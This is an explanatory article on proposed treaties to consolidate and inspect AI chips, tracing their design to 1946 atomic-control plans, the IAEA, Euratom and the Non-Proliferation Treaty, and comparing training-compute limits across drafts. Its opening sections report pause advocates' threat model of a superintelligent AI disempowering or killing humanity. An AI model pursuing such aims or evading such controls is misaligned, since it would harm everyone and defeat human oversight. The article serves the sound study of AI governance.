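# Treaty proposals to consolidate AI chips, and their roots in atomic control

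## What the chip treaties propose and why 1946 comes up

Chip treaties are proposed international agreements that would limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the specialized processors that companies use to build it. Private groups have published several drafts since 2023. The most detailed, from 2025, would have each country count its advanced AI chips, move them into a limited number of declared data centers and let inspectors check what the chips are doing. These drafts draw heavily on the control of atomic energy. In 1946 governments debated a plan for an international authority that would own the plants able to make bomb material. Under the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries keep their own plants, renounce nuclear weapons and admit inspectors.

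The drafts come mainly from pause advocates, who want frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) halted until developers can show that it is safe. They include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in California, and the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI. They mainly fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. An automated process creates a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Pause advocates expect companies to reach ASI before anyone has solved this problem, and they think such a system could disempower or kill humanity, either deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing something else. MIRI's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement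 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also lists war, mass unemployment, misuse by malicious actors and extreme concentrations of power as dangers. Experts disagree about the odds, but according to the proposal, many put the chance of extinction at around 10%.

### Chips, training and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor specialized for training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100, one of the most common as of mid-2025, cost about $30,000 and used roughly as much power as an average American home. Those figures come from *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

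Training produces a model. The chips process enormous amounts of text or other data and gradually adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference is the use of a finished model. When someone types a question, the chips run it through parameters that no longer change. The distinction matters because the treaty proposals are meant to stop large new training runs while leaving existing models in use. The same chips can do both jobs, and an inspector cannot tell which one a rack of chips is doing by looking at it.

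The approach also depends on limiting training before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because running a model takes much less hardware than training it, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it elsewhere. Scher and colleagues accept this, and write that once such a model exists, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means.

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. MIRI's *Summary*, a short account of its treaty proposal from May 2026, estimates that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. According to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the treaty text posted on the book's website in September 2025 (the September draft), an H100 chip performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second in a number format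 common in AI work, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ per day. At that speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one chip some 320 years, or 1,300 chips 90 days. Real runs fall well short of the theoretical speed, and at half speed the developer would need 2,600 chips to finish in 90 days. A developer who wants a large model within months therefore has to run thousands of chips together, and the treaty proposals depend on someone noticing them.

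Chips differ in speed, so the proposals measure stocks of them in H100-equivalents. A chip four times as fast as an H100 counts as four. MIRI puts an H100 at only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The September draft extends its definition of AI chips to hardware that was not designed for AI but can be effectively repurposed for it.

Better algorithms and skilled people also drive AI progress, but they are harder to count than chips. An algorithm is information, so somebody can copy it in a second, send it abroad or remember the main idea. Skilled people are few, but the treaty writers' estimates of their number differ. The essay on the book's website puts those able to improve frontier algorithms in the hundreds or low thousands, though it allows that a cautious count could be much higher. Scher and colleagues say thousands or tens of thousands.

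Chips are easier to monitor and restrict. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, quotes an earlier description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". It is detectable because the largest AI data centers of 2025 held hundreds of thousands of chips, used as much electricity as a small city and gave off heat that satellites can pick up. It is excludable because suppliers can refuse to serve a buyer, and there are very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates most of them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that high-end chips require, each of which is the size of a school bus and weighs 200 tons. According to the website's essay, even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade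 to reproduce this supply chain. Computing power is quantifiable because each chip has a known speed and often a serial number.

Most of this reasoning comes from people who want the treaty. It applies better to new chips and giant sites than to chips that companies have already bought and dispersed. Counting hardware also doesn't measure how well its owner uses it. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips every year, so the 2025 drafts would also restrict some AI research.

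### The proposals since 2023

- March 2023. An open letter had asked for a six-month pause on large AI experiments. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME magazine, wanted an indefinite and worldwide moratorium in which governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the family of chips to which the H100 belongs), cap the computing power of training runs, track every GPU sold and, if need be, destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.
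- 2023. Tolga Bilge proposed a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, a joint international laboratory would do all training above a certain size, and the very largest runs would be off limits to everyone.
- November 2023. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted with Akash Wasil, proposed a ban on AI systems above a set amount of training computation. States would report their own large concentrations of hardware and negotiate later over an agency to verify the reports.
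- 2024. Miotti, Bilge and colleagues (2024), in *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan, set out a sequence of national measures to prevent ASI for 20 years, international institutions to keep the ban from collapsing, and then research toward powerful AI under human control.
- September 2025. The September draft has the full form of a treaty, with articles, commentary and a new international agency. Each country would have to place every covered chip cluster, meaning any linked set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents, in a declared and monitored facility.
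- November 2025. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the revised agreement by Scher and colleagues (the November draft), built around a coalition that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join.
- May 2026. MIRI condensed the fifteen articles of the November draft into its summary and sketched the stages by which Washington and Beijing might arrive at them.

Plans for the hardware became much more specific over these three years. Yudkowsky wanted the big clusters shut down, with no option to keep them running under monitoring. Miotti would have let states keep their hardware where it was if they reported it. The 2025 drafts mainly added consolidation, which means gathering AI chips into a limited number of declared sites where inspectors can monitor them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's announcement of the November agreement (2025) says each coalition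 member would move its chips into "a smaller number of declared data centers", with a strict cap on what anyone could keep in an unmonitored one.

Miotti drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Bilge's proposal. MIRI lists more precedents in its summary, including the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the START agreements on American and Soviet missiles, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The list also includes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, an American domestic law that MIRI cites for its secrecy rules and their enforcement. MIRI does not list the international ownership plan of the same year there, but the plan still comes up because the physical arrangement in the 2025 drafts closely resembles it. In both, the dangerous equipment sits in a few known places, and an international body has a say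 over its use.

### Private drafts and government bills

None of these texts has official standing. The September draft states that its writers "are not policymakers" and are not well versed in international law, and it presents its numbers as guesses. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. News reports up to September 2026 show no government adopting any of the drafts or opening negotiations on one.

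Legislators have moved toward national bans instead. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain early that September. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, calls for a pause on advanced AI and prison terms of up to 20 years for violators (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (Global News, 2026) likened the sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. In Britain, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Andy Burnham to support MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban, but the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

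Pause advocates themselves distinguish a national ban from a treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky recalls telling the people who proposed a national ban on new data centers that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data center abroad. They later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules, and he thinks his remark may have contributed to that change.

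World leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination in September 2026. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed these calls but wanted practical solutions to follow. In the same week, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

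### Ownership, custody and safeguards

An international body can control dangerous equipment in several ways, and the differences are easy to lose in a phrase like "international control".

Ownership means that the body holds title to the plant or material and runs it. In a city waterworks, for example, the city owns the reservoir and pumps, its employees operate them, and households receive water without running a treatment plant. Under a similar arrangement for AI, an international agency would own the chips, staff the data centers and decide who gets computing time.

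Custody means that an international or joint body physically holds an asset, regardless of who owns it. A company could remain the legal owner of chips kept in a building under international guard, but it would have to go through that body to get them back.

Under safeguards, countries or private owners keep their assets but must declare them, account for them and allow inspections. A data center operator, for example, would register its chips, account for every transfer and admit inspectors, but would still run the site.

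Yudkowsky summarizes MIRI's draft treaty as keeping all the expensive specialized chips in a small number of data centers, where nobody could use them except "under international supervision." Pause advocates' shorthand leaves unclear what supervision involves. It could mean that inspectors visit the data centers or that guards control access to the chips.

The choice would matter most if a government changed its mind about the treaty. A state that throws out inspectors already has the chips, the building and the staff. If an international body owns or holds the chips, the state must first seize them, and other countries would probably learn of it at once. But governments are reluctant to hand over valuable property, and Scher and colleagues think no agreement can work without the United States and China, whose strategic interests it would have to accommodate. Negotiators on atomic control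 faced the same trade-off when they argued about the dangerous stage, the part of a production process that leads directly to a weapon. The question is whether the chip treaties revive the 1946 idea that an international body should own that stage, or ban the dangerous result, leave the equipment with its owners and inspect it.

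## How atomic control moved from ownership to inspection

Governments first argued about ownership and inspection in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In January the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls, and Washington needed a plan to present there. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which gave the study to five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three industrial executives. After seven weeks of plant visits and discussion, they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority,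 own and run everything that could lead directly to a bomb.

### Dangerous and safe activities

An atomic bomb needs material that can sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes others to split. In 1946, the two materials that mattered were uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and an enrichment plant has to separate it from the rest. Plutonium forms when uranium spends time in a reactor, and a chemical plant then extracts it. Both start from uranium ore, which limited what had to be controlled. Barnard and colleagues wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if clay or iron could yield atomic energy. Their plan also covered thorium, because a country with some uranium could use thorium to make more bomb material. Rich deposits of uranium and thorium seemed to occur only under special geological conditions, so the Authority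 could hope to know them all. This was too optimistic. Wu (1972) points out in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that uranium later turned up in places where nobody had expected it in 1946.

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three major problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and building the weapon. A plant also counted as dangerous if minor changes would enable it to do one of these things. They listed four kinds of dangerous work:

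- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
- enriching uranium;
- running reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it;
- research on atomic explosives.

Countries and companies could do the rest, mostly under license. Hospitals and laboratories could use radioactive tracers, and universities could run small research reactors, which held too little material for a bomb. Even large power reactors could be in national or private hands if they ran on "denatured" fuel, meaning plutonium or uranium-235 mixed with something that made it unsuitable for explosives. The consultants estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a few bombs.

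The power reactors were the weakest part of this scheme. Only dangerous plants could make their fuel, so the Authority would have to generate about half of all atomic power. Denaturing was also doubtful. According to the State Department's press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, had gathered leading scientists to review the idea within two weeks of the report's publication. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the episode's lessons for AI and other new technologies, Zaidi and Dafoe write that denaturing is not technically possible. That is too strong for uranium, since fuel with only a few percent of uranium-235 cannot explode unless somebody enriches it further. But nobody has found an equally practical method for plutonium.

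The consultants expected the line they had drawn between dangerous and safe to shift. They wanted the Authority to re-examine it constantly, and thought only an organization doing its own research could do this competently.

### Why inspection alone would not be enough

The consultants started with the obvious alternative but unanimously gave it up. Under it, countries would have kept their mines and plants, promised not to make bombs and admitted inspectors.

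Their first reason was technical. Much of the process for making reactor fuel is the same as for making bomb material, so an inspector in a nationally run plant has to work out what the operators intend to do with the product. This requires many inspectors. One estimate in the report was 300 for a single gaseous diffusion enrichment plant. They would have to check individuals as well as accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working.

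Barnard and colleagues doubted that good engineers would take inspection jobs, because they thought the motive for doing so was "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task." They also expected a pure inspectorate to fall behind the technology, since inspectors can't search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. Inspection would also strain relations with the inspected country, because foreigners with special privileges would question its citizens every day, and any threat or bribe, or even an accusation of one, could become a political incident.

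The consultants gave most weight to rivalry. Countries with their own plants would compete for uranium and for technical advantage. Each would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to start a secret program of its own. They thought no inspectorate, however skilled, could withstand that pressure.

Some of this was guesswork about people, and the guess about recruits was wrong. By 1972 Wu could describe the IAEA's inspectors as professionals in handling nuclear materials. But the argument from rivalry doesn't depend on how good the inspectors are. The consultants still accepted inspection, but they wanted to reduce the number of things that needed inspecting until the job became manageable.

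### What an owner-operator adds

Under the consultants' plan, the Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and it would own the material they produced. Countries would lease denatured fuel from it. The Authority's engineers would visit the licensed reactors to give advice, and the consultants expected them to learn more that way than formal inspectors would. The Authority could design its own plants to make the material easy for auditors to follow, and leave a deposit unmined if the output would be too hard to track.

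The main advantage of ownership was that it made violations easy to recognize. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a violation. Nobody would have to establish what the ore was for, because "not the motive but the operation" would be illegal, as the consultants put it. A secret weapons program would have to repeat the whole sequence from mine to bomb, which the consultants thought would be too large an effort to hide. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to an international body such as the International Court, which could then ask the country to grant access.

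The clear signal comes from the monopoly rather than from ownership. A treaty that allowed only registered national plants would also make an unregistered plant a violation in itself. The 2025 chip drafts do this by requiring every covered chip cluster to be in a declared facility. Ownership adds protection at known sites, which a government would have to seize.

The consultants thought a government might try to seize the Authority's plants on its territory. A United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" against that country's army. They therefore wanted the plants and stockpiles spread among countries, in proportions the charter would probably fix. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs and need not be at a disadvantage. At the time, all the large plants were in the United States, so other countries had only American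 good intentions to rely on.

The drawback of this balance was that it would put plants able to make bomb material in countries that had none. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but perhaps only 12 months if it seized a working plant. The consultants accepted the shorter warning time because the balance might discourage seizure. They also wanted to keep stocks of bomb-grade material as small as was economically sensible.

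### Baruch's version

In March 1946, President Truman had appointed Baruch, a 75-year-old financier with a strong reputation in Congress. According to Wu, Baruch resented the publication of the consultants' report because it could reduce him to a "messenger boy", and he won a say in the policy. He presented the result, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), to the Atomic Energy Commission on June 14.

Baruch kept much of the consultants' design. An international authority would have "managerial control or ownership" of all potentially dangerous activities, the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, and the power to license and inspect all other atomic activities. It would manage the plants that made bomb material and own what they produced. Baruch repeated the argument about the unambiguous danger signal and also wanted plants and stockpiles spread around the world.

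Baruch's main change to the ownership scheme concerned the mines, and Wu traces it to his advisers and the mining industry. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on the delegation, doubted that one organization could manage all the world's deposits. A mining executive warned of trouble over wages and friction between managers of different nationalities. John Hancock, a banker, pointed out that in some countries uranium was a by-product of mines on which much of the economy depended, and that these countries would never hand them over. Baruch settled on the word "dominion", which left the form of control to be worked out for each type of deposit. According to a later American memorandum, the Authority would own all uranium and thorium once they had been produced. The United States had therefore begun to retreat from ownership before the Soviet Union replied.

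Baruch also doubted that denaturing was an effective safeguard, and he demanded guaranteed punishment for violators, with no great power able to veto it. Zaidi and Dafoe consider his version more hawkish and friendlier to business than the original. They suggest several likely motives, including his wish to be seen as the plan's author and to protect the United States if the Soviet Union broke its word.

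### The Soviet counterproposals

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on June 19. His draft convention would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require all existing ones to be destroyed within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. A committee would then study how to ensure that countries complied. The veto would remain. The proposal became known as the Gromyko plan, though one historian Wu quotes thought it was only a set of principles.

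The two governments disagreed about whether atomic disarmament or international control should come first. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, argued that giving up the atomic monopoly in one step would leave the Soviets militarily superior. Gromyko's proposed ban would have required the United States to do that before any control system existed. The sequence in the American plan was no more acceptable to Moscow. According to an article published by the IAEA, foreign staff would have entered the Soviet Union to survey its uranium long before the United States had to surrender its bombs.

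Gromyko objected to inspection too. In July 1946 he told a committee of the Commission that the proposed inspections were incompatible with national sovereignty, and that "no inspection as such" could guarantee peace. A year later his government offered limited inspection. Under the Soviet *Proposals on atomic energy control* (1947), countries would keep their mines and plants. An international commission would periodically inspect the ones they declared, and could also investigate suspected violations.

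Most of the Commission thought the Soviet offer inadequate. It would not allow inspectors to be stationed permanently in a country, and the majority complained that it virtually ignored secret plants. According to Wu, the United States dismissed the proposed inspections as "concerned chiefly with bookkeeping and reports". Yet the system governments eventually adopted is closer to the Soviet offer than to the American plan, because it leaves plants in national hands and relies heavily on bookkeeping.

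### The votes, and why the talks failed

On December 30, 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. Even this first report did not require international ownership of mines or of ore in the ground. A second report, in September 1947, described the agency's ownership as a trust held for the member states jointly. Ten members approved it, the Soviet Union voted against it, and Poland abstained.

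In its third report, in May 1948, the Commission acknowledged that it had reached an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the Commission's reports. On November 4 the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the vote was not binding. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The Assembly suspended the Commission's work that November and dissolved the Commission in January 1952.

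Historians disagree about whether either government wanted an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", given the mistrust and the conflicts of interest around the world. They think that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and then negotiated for propaganda, as the Soviets did. They also cite the historian Shane Maddock's harsher view that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda from the start. But they find every sign that the people who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report sincerely believed in it. Wu puts more of the blame on American diplomacy, which she thinks relied too much on a technical plan and gave too little attention to what the Soviets needed.

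The evidence on the Soviet side is thinner. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. According to the historian Adam Ulam, whom Wu quotes, one reason was that the Soviet government regarded Western ignorance of the country's condition as one of its greatest diplomatic assets. Foreigners travelling around the country in search of uranium would have ended that ignorance.

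The Atomic Development Authority was never set up, so its failure in negotiations is better evidence of what governments will accept than of whether it would have worked. Gromyko called the concept of international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let a foreign body interfere in a country's internal affairs. American mining companies also objected, for commercial reasons.

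Zaidi and Dafoe also draw a more hopeful lesson from how a proposal that would normally seem naive became official American policy within months, helped by a recent war, public fear of the bomb and the scientists' prestige. But they warn that AI would be harder to control, because private companies develop it and businesses around the world already depend on it. Its supply chain also appears harder to control without disrupting industry than the nuclear supply chain.

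### The IAEA and its unused store

President Eisenhower revived the idea of international custody on a smaller scale in December 1953. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech, he proposed that the nuclear powers contribute some of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) to a new agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful use. Governments adopted the Statute of this agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in October 1956, and it came into force in July 1957. The IAEA handled very little material, and its work became mainly technical help and inspection.

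The Statute gives the IAEA no monopoly, so a member can build any nuclear plant without the agency's permission. The agency applies safeguards to projects it has helped, or to other activities when the countries concerned request them. In an early case in 1959, it arranged the supply of three tonnes of natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor. In such projects, the Statute allows it to examine the plant's design, require records and reports, and send inspectors. If a country breaks the rules, the agency can stop helping and call for the return of the materials.

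Reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and under Article XII the IAEA can also require a country to deposit any plutonium beyond what it needs for its peaceful reactors and research, "in order to prevent stockpiling". The country keeps its right to the material and can ask for it back for peaceful use under safeguards. In the terms used for chips, the IAEA has custody without ownership. A government planning to make bombs with the deposited plutonium would first have to ask for it back and give a reason.

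The IAEA has never put the clause into practice. From 1978 to 1982 a group of experts from member countries tried to turn it into a working system of international plutonium storage. They couldn't agree on the most important question, which was how freely a country could withdraw its plutonium. If the agency could refuse, countries that had invested in plutonium fuel would depend on its permission. If it had to return the material on request, the store would provide little more than advance notice of withdrawals.

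### Euratom's ownership on paper

International ownership did survive in Western Europe. In March 1957, France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries signed the treaty that created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). The treaty makes "special fissile materials" the property of the Community. The term covers plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium and which can be used in bombs.

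Under the next article of the treaty, the Community has little of the control that ownership seems to give it. Member states, persons and companies have an "unlimited right of use and consumption" of material that has properly come into their possession, subject to safeguards, health rules and the purchasing rights of a common supply agency. A power company can therefore load, burn and store fuel that legally belongs to the Community. The company runs the reactor, and no Community official has to release the fuel first.

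Euratom's ownership of nuclear material has some practical effect. Euratom has its own inspectors, and the European Commission can punish a serious breach by withdrawing the material or putting the company under outside administration for up to four months. But ownership does little to restrain a government that wants bombs. It covers only material under Euratom safeguards, and the treaty exempts material that a member is processing for defense. France, a founding member, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Ownership without control of the plants did nothing to stop France, and the treaty's drafters had not meant it to.

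### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in July 1968 and which took effect in March 1970, ended the attempt to take the dangerous stage out of national control. It sets separate rules for the five members that had exploded a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They may not help others acquire nuclear weapons, and they promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to cooperate in using it.

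Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member without nuclear weapons may own an enrichment plant or extract plutonium, but it may not make a bomb or hide material from the inspectors. The consultants of 1946 thought no country should own such a plant or extract plutonium. The Acheson-Lilienthal report called this kind of arrangement hopeless, though it hadn't considered a version in which five countries keep their weapons. The treaty is much easier to sign than one based on international ownership, because no member has to hand over a mine or a power station. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three built bombs.

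### How inspectors account for nuclear material

In 1971 the IAEA's board approved a model for the safeguards agreements that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. Its stated aim is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and the risk of detection should also deter governments from trying. Under the model, material accounting is the fundamental method, and seals and cameras support it by showing whether anyone has moved something between inspections.

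Accounting works much like a stock check in a warehouse. Each plant consists of one or more areas with measured entrances and exits. The operator measures what is in the area at the start of a period, adds what arrives, subtracts what leaves and then measures what is there at the end. Any gap between the books and the final measurement is "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

MUF = starting stock + additions − removals − ending stock

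Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg. It should have 120 kg left. If the operator finds 118.5 kg, 1.5 kg is unaccounted for. The missing material may not be theft, since instruments have errors and some plutonium sticks to pipes. The country reports the figures to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare them with the plant's records and take their own measurements.

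The amount of missing material that should cause alarm depends on the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This amount allows for losses during manufacture.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
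| Low-enriched uranium (less than 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The IAEA also sets targets for how quickly it should detect missing nuclear material, based on how long a country would need to turn that material into a weapon. The standard target is about a month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched and natural uranium.

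Some experts think the quantities are too large. In the mid-1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer could make a bomb with about 1 kg of plutonium, and that the IAEA should lower its figure to match. Large plants are hard to monitor even with the existing figure. If a plant extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measurements are accurate to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore takes stock more often at such plants and keeps inspectors and instruments there continuously. The consultants of 1946 had foreseen this difficulty when they estimated that one enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors.

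The consultants considered control of raw materials the Authority's first task, but under the 1971 model, mines are outside routine inspection and full safeguards begin only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

For everything after that point, the rules restore part of the 1946 warning system without international ownership. A country must declare all its nuclear material, so enriching uranium at an undeclared plant is a violation whatever the purpose. But this gives warning only if someone finds the plant. Iraq, a member of the treaty, admitted inspectors to its declared sites through the 1980s while it worked on enrichment in undeclared facilities, some of them at the same nuclear center the inspectors visited. The outside world learned the scale of the program only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol,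 a voluntary agreement under which countries declare more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and give inspectors wider access.

Finding violations also doesn't help if the country leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal the following month. It already had a reactor, a plant for extracting plutonium and about 8,000 spent fuel rods that the inspectors had been watching. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

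## Setting the limits on chips, training and research

In 1946 the dangerous stage of atomic production ran from the uranium mine to the bomb. For AI, the chain runs from the chip factory to the data center, the training run and the finished model, which people then use. The drafter of a chip treaty has to decide where on this chain the danger begins before choosing numerical limits.

### Why the drafts limit training

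The 2025 drafts treat training as the point of danger, because controls that start with the finished model would probably come too late. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run it, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the option of restraining AI. The top openly released models are about a terabyte each, small enough to fit on an ordinary external drive. Even a government that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to its rivals.

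Barnett defines a dangerous model broadly. The definition includes a model that could substantially help build a directly harmful successor, and one that somebody could modify to do that or to cause harm directly. The consultants of 1946 reasoned similarly when they counted a plant as dangerous if minor changes would let it make bomb material.

A stricter treaty could treat the chips themselves as the dangerous stage, end their production and destroy the existing stock. Breakout (reaching the forbidden result before others can act) would then take much longer, since a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. Scher and colleagues considered this option but decided that the gain was not clearly worth losing everything the chips do now, provided that inspectors can monitor how owners use them.

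The November draft limits FLOP as a substitute for limiting what an AI can do, because nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training, and a test afterwards may be too late. It defines ASI as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and no inspector could safely test for that. Under Article II, the parties would assume that any unauthorized development beyond the limits was aimed at ASI. A company that exceeded them could not plead a harmless purpose, just as an unlicensed uranium mine would have been a violation under the 1946 proposals for atomic control, whatever the ore was for.

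FLOP is only a rough guide to danger. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that a smaller run with better data and algorithms often produces the more capable model. Researchers also know little about how much capability developers can add after the main training run, or by letting a finished model work longer on each question. But developers can estimate a run's FLOP before starting it, and outsiders can check the total. Other measures have worse problems. According to Scholefield and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* recommends FLOP over parameter count because it is easier to monitor. PauseAI would add a test of whether a planned model is likely to exceed GPT-4, but admits that this is hard to predict and may be hard to enforce.

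### How chips differ from bomb material

Like plutonium and enriched uranium, AI chips are expensive and very hard to make in secret. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML have near-monopolies, and Scher and colleagues point out that two or three companies dominate the special high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Probably only two or three plants support the process used to make most AI chips. China's emerging domestic industry is a partial exception.

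A bomb destroys its plutonium, however, but a chip that finishes one training run can start another the same day. The IAEA can therefore treat 8 kg of plutonium as roughly a bomb's worth, while no number of chips corresponds to one dangerous model. A thousand H100s could do in 12 days what 16 could do in two years. This is why the 2025 drafts need a limit on the size of a training run and a separate limit on the size of an unmonitored cluster. It helps inspectors that AI chips typically last only a few years in service, so a hidden stock loses its value, while hidden plutonium stays usable for decades.

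A chip treaty would interrupt a much bigger business than atomic control would have in 1946. Private companies own most AI chips, and most of the chips also serve ordinary purposes, such as running programs that answer questions, write software and analyze medical images. Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium have few civilian uses, and in 1946 the American government owned the only large plants that made them.

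The same chips yield more capability each year as methods improve, and this difference from nuclear material causes the drafters the most trouble. Bomb designers have also learned to use less plutonium, but a chain reaction still requires a minimum amount. Nobody knows of such a minimum for AI. Scher and colleagues observe that today's models need far more data than a human learner does, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible.

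### The limits in each draft

Most of the proposals have a lower limit where oversight starts and a higher one where a ban starts. In his 2023 treaty, Miotti called them the Danger Threshold and the Moratorium Threshold. Between the two, developers would have to show they were following rules on matters such as information security, risk assessment and outside audits. His ban covered possessing and using a model as well as developing it. Read literally, it would have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

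The 2025 drafts allow existing models to stay in use. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these were free to download. A treaty could not recall them, but it could stop large improvements to them. The drafts therefore set a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training of a model after its first large run. Any training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training.

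| Proposal | Oversight from (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ |
| Bilge | 10²³ (only a joint laboratory may go further) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | none given |
| 2025 drafts, new models | 10²² | 10²⁴ |
| 2025 drafts, existing models | 10²² | 10²³ |

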